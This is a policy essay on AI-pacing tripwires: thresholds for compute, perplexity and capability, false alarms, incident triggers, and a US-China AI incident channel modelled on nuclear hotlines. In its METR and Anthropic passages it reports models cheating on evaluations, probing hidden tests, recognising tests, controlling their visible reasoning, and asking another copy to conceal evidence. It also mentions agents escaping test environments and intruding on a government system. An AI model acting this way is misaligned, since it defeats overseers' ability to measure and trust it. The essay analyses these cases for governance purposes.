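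Casualties can also reduce public support for a war. *Battlefield Casualties, Media, and Public Support for Foreign Interventions* used the timing of surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries in the Afghanistan coalition and found that soldiers' deaths increased public demand for withdrawal. These deaths came during a long war, so the finding is weaker evidence of how people would react in the first hours of a new one.

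Supporters of tripwires have some good replies. People answering a survey about an imaginary attack may not feel what they would after a real one. Leaders can also stir up or calm public anger, so opinion before they speak is an imperfect guide to what a government will do. Deterrence depends on what the attacker expects, and although the United States fought in Korea in 1950, Stalin had already approved the invasion by then. By Schelling's logic, even a modest chance of a very large war might deter an attacker, and a small shift in public opinion doesn't rule that out.

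The surveys are less encouraging for AI agreements that rely on reputation. Musgrave and Ward found that the modest effect of an attack seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern about the country's reputation. A developer that secretly continues training during a pause kills no one, so the public has little to avenge. Its partners would need some other penalty, such as a forfeited deposit or the loss of its license to train. They would have to impose it before the developer finished its model, or they would face a fait accompli.

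## Can a threshold be measured well enough to set off a fixed response?

A partner can confiscate a deposit only if everyone accepts that a model has crossed the threshold. The 30-day rule avoided this problem by referring to "a stated test". To apply such a rule, the two developers and the government would have to choose what to measure and what value counts as crossing the threshold.

| Measure | What it counts | Who can check it | How a developer could avoid it |
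|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | The developer, and partly the owner of the data center | Train more efficiently, or label the work as something else |
| Capability test | Success at a dangerous task | Outside testers, with whatever access the developer grants | Supply a weaker version of the model, or test it half-heartedly |
| Time horizon | Length of the tasks that a model completes half the time | Outside testers with tasks the model hasn't seen | Exploit the scoring rule for cheating |
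| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Mainly the developer; outsiders need the raw model and fresh text | Improve the model after this stage of training |
| Incident severity | Harm done or narrowly avoided | The developer sees the cause, other people see the harm | Don't look, or treat each event separately |

### Compute says less each year

Training compute is easy to count in advance, and a very large run is hard to hide from the company that owns the chips. But it has become only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Many took far less, including models that advanced the frontier.

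California's SB 53 uses the same number to decide which companies it covers, so a new company as efficient as Anthropic could build near-frontier models without falling under the law.

Suppose that each year developers need a third of the compute they needed the year before for the same performance. A model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024 would then take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

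in 2026. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A developer that does want to stay under the line can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a finished model reason for longer.

Someone must also decide which computing counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to use compute for safety work and for serving customers. Because each exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their research, they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. This seems the right way to err, but a trigger that was supposed to need only counting would then also need a person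 to classify the work.

### What perplexity catches and misses

OpenAI's proposed limits rely mainly on perplexity, which does register gains in efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

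Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the case for using perplexity to measure a threshold. He thinks that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a very large predictor on a great deal of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of the result. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

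Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for a general measure, because a limit on perplexity could stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. But the limit is also very hard to choose, because by his account it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

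Mint's *Explained* repeats the faults that Pachocki himself finds in perplexity as a measure. Results are hard to compare between developers because they train on different data and test on different text. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable but does not reduce its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, where the remaining errors come from unpredictability in the text itself.

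The floor, the level below which error cannot fall, matters when setting a series of limits. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 removes a sixth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good results. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests and comes from the research group Epoch AI.

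| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

Those models are old, and the relationship may have become stronger since. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. Perplexity would therefore have been a poor alarm in 2025 but might be a better one now. However, a rule limiting perplexity would give developers a reason to go back to improving models by other means. Kaplan expects this and worries that it could make models less safe, since faulty rewards can teach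 a model to pursue a high score for its own sake.

Two companies can't yet set a trigger at the same loss value either. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan says readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units. A joint trigger would need a common body of text that neither developer had trained on, and a common unit, since models break text into pieces of different sizes. Both problems look solvable. The gains from reinforcement learning are a harder problem, because even a perfect measurement of loss would miss them.

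### A trigger set at 24 hours

Time horizons measure the finished model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's method, which uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day. METR records how often a model completes each task and estimates the length at which it would succeed half the time. In simplified form, the fitted curve is

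$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

In June, METR (2026) tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests used to grade it.

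Suppose the developers had agreed to halt when any model's 50 percent horizon passed 24 hours.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range | Yes |

Depending on which of the three figures a tripwire uses, the same model's behavior on the same tasks would either let everyone continue or trigger an industry-wide halt. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

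The agreement could specify the scoring rule in advance, such as METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure. Under that rule, the more a model cheats, the lower its measured horizon and the safer it looks, even though breaking into a hidden test suite takes skill and is itself worrying. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that found the answer may not be able to do the work. Leaving out attempts that involve cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

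Agreeing on a scoring rule would not be enough. Under the usual rule the estimate is 11.3 hours, but the interval extends to 40 hours, past the 24-hour threshold. The drafters would have to say whether the trigger fires when the best estimate crosses the threshold or only when nearly the whole interval does. With an interval this wide, the second option would miss many models that had crossed it. The 24-hour threshold is also near the limit of what the tasks can measure, as any threshold chosen to catch the next generation of models is likely to be.

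METR thinks the wording of the task instructions and surrounding prompts can change how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore change its model's score without falsifying anything, by asking for different instructions and giving a good reason.

### Models that recognize a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use can in principle behave differently in each, and a tripwire relies on the model behaving the same way in both. METR's observation doesn't prove that the model hid any ability.

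Developers also report problems with measuring their models. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, according to IT之家, but Kaplan warns that the trend is harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested. He also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling, on request, what appears in its written reasoning, which testers read for signs of deception. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations and current auditing methods to become less effective.

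METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior partly reassuring because it was open enough for OpenAI to notice, and OpenAI passed on what it found. The incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behavior, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's systems to tell whether a clean result meant the model was safer or more deceptive.

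Outside testers' access depends on the developer. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version of the model without guardrails, which is more than outside testers often get. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

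### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless models. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{18}{18 + 49} \approx 27\%$$

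An alarm like this still raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 2 percent to 27 percent, while a model that passes has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. An alarm therefore easily justifies examining the model more closely, but it is a much weaker reason to make a competitor stop work.

A joint trigger multiplies the problem, because one developer's false alarm halts everyone. If four developers each test five harmless models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

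$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The natural remedy is to require two tests to agree. If the tests are independent, both flag 81 percent of the dangerous models ($0.9 \times 0.9$) and only 0.25 percent of the harmless ones ($0.05 \times 0.05$). Now the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.81}{0.02 \times 0.81 + 0.98 \times 0.0025} \approx 87\%$$

If both tests must be positive to fire the trigger, the yearly chance of a false alarm among those 20 harmless models falls to about 5 percent, but the share of dangerous models that go undetected rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. If either test were enough, only 1 percent would go undetected, but just 17 percent of alarms would be real. The choice depends on whether a needless halt or a missed danger is worse, and a developer and a government may well disagree about that.

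Two AI evaluations are unlikely to be independent. Testers often use the same public tasks and the same methods for getting the best performance from a model. They may also receive the same version of the model from the same developer. A model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the other. If Pachocki is right that new abilities appear without warning, both testers may also fail to test for the same new ability.

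Suppose the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms and confirms 95 percent of its correct ones. About 41 percent of confirmed alarms are then real, instead of 87 percent, and the tests miss about 14 percent of dangerous models. In the worst case, the second test always agrees with the first, so the parties pay for it and learn nothing new.

These rates are invented. To measure the real ones, testers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous, and nobody has one. Any agreement that states a false-alarm rate for its test is therefore relying on a guess, or on results from models trained to misbehave.

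### Incidents that nobody counts

An incident trigger depends on events in the world, so a model can't avoid setting it off by behaving well in a laboratory. The difficulty is noticing the event. Gomez and colleagues tried their eight criteria on ten cases, asking whether the scheme would have led to an international response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the answer changed. Five cases came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

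The scheme worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked poorly on harm that accumulates. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but together the images were a severe harm.

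Gomez and colleagues report that grouping the images raised the case to the level for escalation, even though it never met the scale's numerical description of level 4 in any one category of harm. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores up. The assessors apparently used their judgment to reach the sensible answer, which an automatic rule would not have produced.

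Existing laws can miss incidents. Most require confirmed harm, but a developer that discovers a theft of model weights usually can't see what the thief does with them. Laws also tend to assess events one at a time. Some legal tests are nearly impossible to apply quickly, such as the EU's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds for catastrophe are much clearer (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both.

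These faults stem from how information is distributed. Developers see most early warnings but have the least reason to report them, while those who see the harm often can't trace it to a model. Sometimes the developer has no warning. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado observe that certain state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

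The study is a limited guide to automatic rules. Its ten cases were chosen to cover different risks, so they can reveal gaps but can't show how often the criteria would trigger a response needlessly in a normal year. The researchers also acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds tested what happens when nobody has discretion over a payment. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak satisfied a formula, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. The formula used deaths, spread between countries and growth in cases, and it allowed no payment until 12 weeks after an outbreak began. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020. The scheme, which included related insurance contracts, paid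 about $196 million that April, when the virus was already almost everywhere. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country.

The formula worked as written. Investors wanted conditions that no official could interpret loosely, so the designers set it to trigger only after countable deaths had occurred. An AI trigger that requires confirmed harm would probably be late for the same reason.

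### Staying just below the line

The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states gain ground in a crisis without starting a war. He identifies four weaknesses that they look for in the other side's red lines: a line may be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, each side found a move that the other's threats didn't cover. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without attacking the Western troops there. The Western powers then flew supplies over the blockade, and the Soviets would have had to shoot down the aircraft to stop them.

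AI thresholds have all four weaknesses. A model trained with $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is no more dangerous than one trained with $0.98 \times 10^{25}$, so a line between them is arbitrary. Partners will hesitate to impose a large penalty over such a small difference. Amodei's phrase "much more capable" is imprecise. Outsiders can rarely verify how a company uses a model internally. A limit on perplexity alone is incomplete, because developers can get around it with reinforcement learning.

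Fixing one weakness in a threshold often worsens another. Replacing "much more capable" with a score removes the vagueness but makes it more arbitrary. Adding a second measure to close a gap gives the parties one more thing to verify. Round numbers help a little, since $10^{25}$ is easy to remember and nobody seems to have picked it to suit one company.

A developer that stops just short of a threshold may be complying with it, like a driver who keeps to 69 miles an hour where the limit is 70. This becomes a problem when the measured number no longer reflects the danger, as happened with o3, because the developer can then hold the number down while the danger grows.

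### Precise or deliberately vague?

One response to these problems is to leave the threshold vague on purpose. A developer that doesn't know exactly where the line is can't stop just short of it. The certifier can also weigh evidence that a fixed formula wouldn't cover, and ignore an obviously wrong result, such as a low score that a model got by cheating.

Vague thresholds are a particular problem between rivals. A cautious developer will stay well away from an uncertain line, while a bold one will assume it is further off. The rule then slows the cautious company most, which a joint trigger was supposed to prevent. A vague threshold also makes it easier to adopt a lenient reading, as the Western powers did when the Berlin Wall went up. After a failed test, each party will have strong reasons to prefer one interpretation, and they will be arguing about it when the response is due.

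A precise threshold lets everyone plan and makes a breach easier to prove. It also makes errors predictable, which can help or do harm. The classified threshold in the US testing scheme is meant to combine the advantages of precise and vague thresholds. This might work for one government dealing with domestic companies, but it would be hard to use between governments, because each would have to either trust a threshold it couldn't see or share the secret.

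The strength of the response should probably decide the matter. A precise trigger can be crude if all it does is start an inspection, because a false alarm costs a few days of somebody's time. None of the five measures is yet reliable enough to halt several companies for a month with no one checking the result. (How to build in that check is a question of design.)

METR used judgment instead of a formula to assess GPT-5.6 Sol. It had three time-horizon estimates and no confidence in any of them, so it looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment was probably sounder than a 24-hour rule would have been. But OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a competitor that had to stop or continue based on them would want to see them first.

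## Can other parties be told before a trigger fires?

A competitor that sees the scores on Friday evening has only a weekend to act on them. Before the second developer had to halt anything, somebody could have reduced the surprise by telling it that the rule existed, that a model was close to the threshold, that the model had crossed it, and that a response was about to begin. How early a party can send each of these four notices depends mostly on the trigger.

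| Notice | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Incident trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | Once the parties agree on it | Once the parties agree on it | Once the parties agree on it |
| The threshold is near | Weeks ahead, from the training plan | As a forecast, or from an easier early test | Rarely; a near miss may give some warning |
| Someone has crossed it | The same day | After testing | After somebody discovers the event |
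| A response is about to start | Before it starts | Before it starts | Before it starts, unless the danger is immediate |

### What a developer can know ahead

Compute gives the most warning. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The run reaches $10^{26}$ FLOP after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

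The developer could wait until about day 15 to give two weeks' notice of the crossing, and by then it would know how fast its chips were actually running. The same run would pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP on day 3, so two weeks' notice of that would have to be given before training began, based on the plan. The same is true of $10^{26}$ FLOP for a cluster of a million chips, which would reach it in under three days. Plans change and runs fail, so some of these notices would be for crossings that never happened. That seems tolerable if the notice is only a request that others get ready.

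A developer can forecast the result of a capability test, but not very well. Take the 24-hour time-horizon trigger and METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and suppose that horizons double every four months. A model would then reach 24 hours in

$$4 \times \log_2\left(\frac{24}{11.3}\right) \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

But METR's interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. The crossing was nine months away if the true figure was 5 hours, and had already happened if it was 40. A rival would learn little about when to prepare from a notice based on this forecast.

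The date of the test is much easier to announce than its result, because announcing the date requires no prediction. If the first developer says on the 1st that it will test a model on the 10th and report by the 15th, the second can avoid starting an expensive run on the 14th. However, the announcement reveals that the first developer has a new model almost ready, which it might prefer to keep quiet.

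Incidents allow the least warning. A developer can report that its agents keep looking for ways out of their test environment, but it can't predict when they will escape.

The party that carries out a response controls when it starts, so it can nearly always warn others beforehand. A developer that has to stop a run on Wednesday can tell its customers and its cloud provider on Monday. Sabotage is an exception, because a government that warned its target would give it time to defend itself.

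### How the nuclear powers did it

Governments have exchanged warnings like these about weapons since the 1960s. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send and translate, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced his final concession over public radio. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". Washington's first message, sent on August 30, was the typists' test sentence about a quick brown fox, according to *Téléphone rouge*, a newsletter from the French AI safety group CeSIA.

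The hotline did not require anyone to send anything, but it proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying toward the scene only to investigate. Without this notice of the American response, the Soviet government might have seen warplanes taking off and guessed at the reason.

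The later agreements made some messages compulsory. Under the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of war. They had to do the same if their warning systems picked up unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems. Each also had to announce any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

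The 1988 agreement extended launch notices to every intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missile fired in any direction. The launching country must give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather doesn't require a new one.

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, applies to the members of the OSCE, a security organization that includes the United States, Russia and most of Europe. It requires at least 42 days' notice of any exercise that reaches 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks or certain other thresholds. An exercise that a commander calls without warning the troops taking part is exempt from the 42 days, and the other states are told when it begins.

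| Agreement | What calls for a message | When | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing; either side may write | Any time | A standing contact for emergencies |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained nuclear incident, or unidentified objects on warning systems | Immediately | Notice of an escaped agent, or of an intrusion of unknown origin |
| Launch agreement, 1988 | Any launch of a strategic ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | Notice of a large training run |
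| Vienna Document | A large military exercise | At least 42 days before | A calendar of planned runs and tests |

The notice periods reflect how much time the receiver needs. A radar crew only needs to know that tomorrow's missile launch is a test, so a day is enough. Foreign observers who want to watch an exercise need longer because they have to arrange travel. For AI, the second developer may need a week or two to bring a run to a convenient stopping point, and a government institute may need longer to assemble testers.

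Announcing a missile launch revealed little, because both countries had satellites and radars that would detect it anyway. The receiver could also use them to check that the missile flew where the notice said it would. A rival has no comparable way to watch a training run, so an AI notice reveals more than a launch notice did, and the other side has less reason to believe it.

### The rocket that Norway had announced

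On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northwest coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket flew away from Russia and came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

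Weeks before the launch, Norway's foreign ministry had notified neighboring governments in writing, including Russia's, but nobody passed the message to the radar crew. The 1988 agreement didn't help because Norway was not a party to it and it did not cover scientific rockets.

Analysts still disagree about how close the incident came to disaster. Russia and the West were on fairly good terms at the time, which must have made a surprise attack seem unlikely. The warning failed because Norway sent its letter to the Russian government, not directly to the few officers on shift who needed it. The letter also gave a launch window of several weeks, so even a crew that had read it in December might not have remembered it on the day.

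An AI notice could fail the same way. If American officials tell China's foreign ministry about an escaped agent, the warning helps only if it reaches the engineers watching the network that the agent has entered. Suppose that a warning has to pass through five people or offices: the engineers who notice the escape, the company's leadership, a government agency, the officials who run the channel, and their counterparts abroad. If each passes it on correctly and in time with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that it arrives is

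$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

Regular practice can raise that figure. The fox sentence tested the line, and a test message that has to reach a network engineer and come back would reveal the weak step before there is an emergency.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to build something like the hotline, but for AI. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials proposed the idea when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before that month's summit. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It has no verification or enforcement and does not limit what either country may build.

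The two governments then published nearly matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference has no practical effect, but it is slightly discouraging because the governments still have to agree on what "incident" means.

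Trump also limited what he was willing to share, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the same summit, the governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each country would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

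That leaves a gap that was not in the 1971 agreement, which required the nuclear powers to report both accidents with their own weapons and unexplained objects on their screens. Under Bessent's version, a government that finds an unknown AI agent in its power grid has no duty to tell anyone, because it doesn't know whose model it is. Asking the other side would be most useful in that situation.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety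 risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

After the trip, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

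### What counts as an incident?

The public statements before Shenzhen didn't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Experts differ on which incidents the planned US-China AI channel would cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo expects it to cover cases where an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

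A case from June 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, Triolo's definition would have required a message to Beijing, while Chan's probably would not. Triolo's seems better for avoiding a misunderstanding, because the country that owns the server may discover the intrusion before anyone has been harmed and start to guess at the cause. But Triolo's definition would also produce many more messages, and officials who receive one every day may stop reading them carefully.

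Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can readily report an accident, and it might report an attack by criminals using a model made in its country if it knew about one, but it is very unlikely to announce its own attack. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

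Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff should answer, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutions. This needs settling because the two governments sent different kinds of people to their AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to different aims. China seemed to treat the dialogue as one part of stabilizing the whole relationship, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk. If that difference persists, an American engineer trying to share a list of affected servers may reach a Chinese diplomat who needs permission from his superiors to accept it.

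The other party may also not answer. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers and China declined. A hotline can't prevent this, but a rule requiring staff to acknowledge messages within, say, 15 minutes would let a party confirm that it received a warning without agreeing to discuss it.

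### The companies know first

The usual model for the AI channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created under a 1987 agreement and which carry the missile-launch notices and other arms control messages around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in the model, partly because short messages in a fixed format would force Washington and Beijing to work out technical and organizational questions they have so far avoided.

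She says its main limit is that private companies hold the information about frontier AI, whereas the governments that sent nuclear notices owned the missiles and so had the information themselves. Washington mostly relies on companies to come forward, and some of the recent hacking incidents became public only because a company reported itself. She thinks a channel between governments is of little use unless each government also regulates its own developers. Triolo agrees that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to settle on a threshold for telling each other.

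The domestic systems are incomplete. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examined emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system, and found no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. The companies' safety frameworks did not share a consistent approach to escalation, and governments had no common way to analyze the danger and did not agree on its best warning signs.

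California's reporting law has taken effect since that study came out, so part of the gap has closed. But a deadline for filing a report doesn't establish when to declare an emergency. A state official who receives a company's report on day 15 still has no rule for when to alert Washington, and Washington has none for when to alert Beijing. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and governments to protect employees who disclose a problem their employer has kept quiet.

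The delay matters because an attack on an important network may allow very little time to respond. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. No reporting law works that quickly, so in these cases a company would need permission to contact the government's operators directly, before its lawyers had established whether the event legally counted as an incident.

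### How to show that an intrusion was an accident

Even if a warning gets through, it may not reassure the government that receives it. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers AI agents that gain access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations. He calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" but writes that it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". According to EconoTimes, he also thinks the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

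The mistake could do great harm. Al-Sayed points out that conventional and nuclear command systems are already entangled, and that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review allows nuclear use after some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks.

BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that Jiang's proposed hotline would let officials say whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option matters because it will often be the only honest answer in the first hour. A government that had to either confess or deny might guess, and a wrong denial would ruin its credibility for the rest of the crisis.

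A bare denial doesn't prove much, though, because an attacker would send one too. Suppose China finds an American model inside its power grid and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Washington says it was an accident. An innocent government would always say so, and a guilty one would say so 90 percent of the time. The chance of an attack is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 18\%$$

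so the message has changed almost nothing.

Washington could do more. It could have the developer shut the agents down at a stated minute, so that Chinese engineers would see the activity stop, and hand over a list of every system the agents had entered and how they got in. An attacker would be reluctant to do this, since it would lose its access. If an innocent government managed it 80 percent of the time and a guilty one did it only 10 percent of the time, the chance of an attack would fall to

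$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 3\%$$

These percentages are invented, and the method has limits. An attacker that had already copied what it wanted would lose little by shutting down and looking helpful. The list would also expose flaws the developer's model had discovered, and American agencies might want to keep some of those for themselves.

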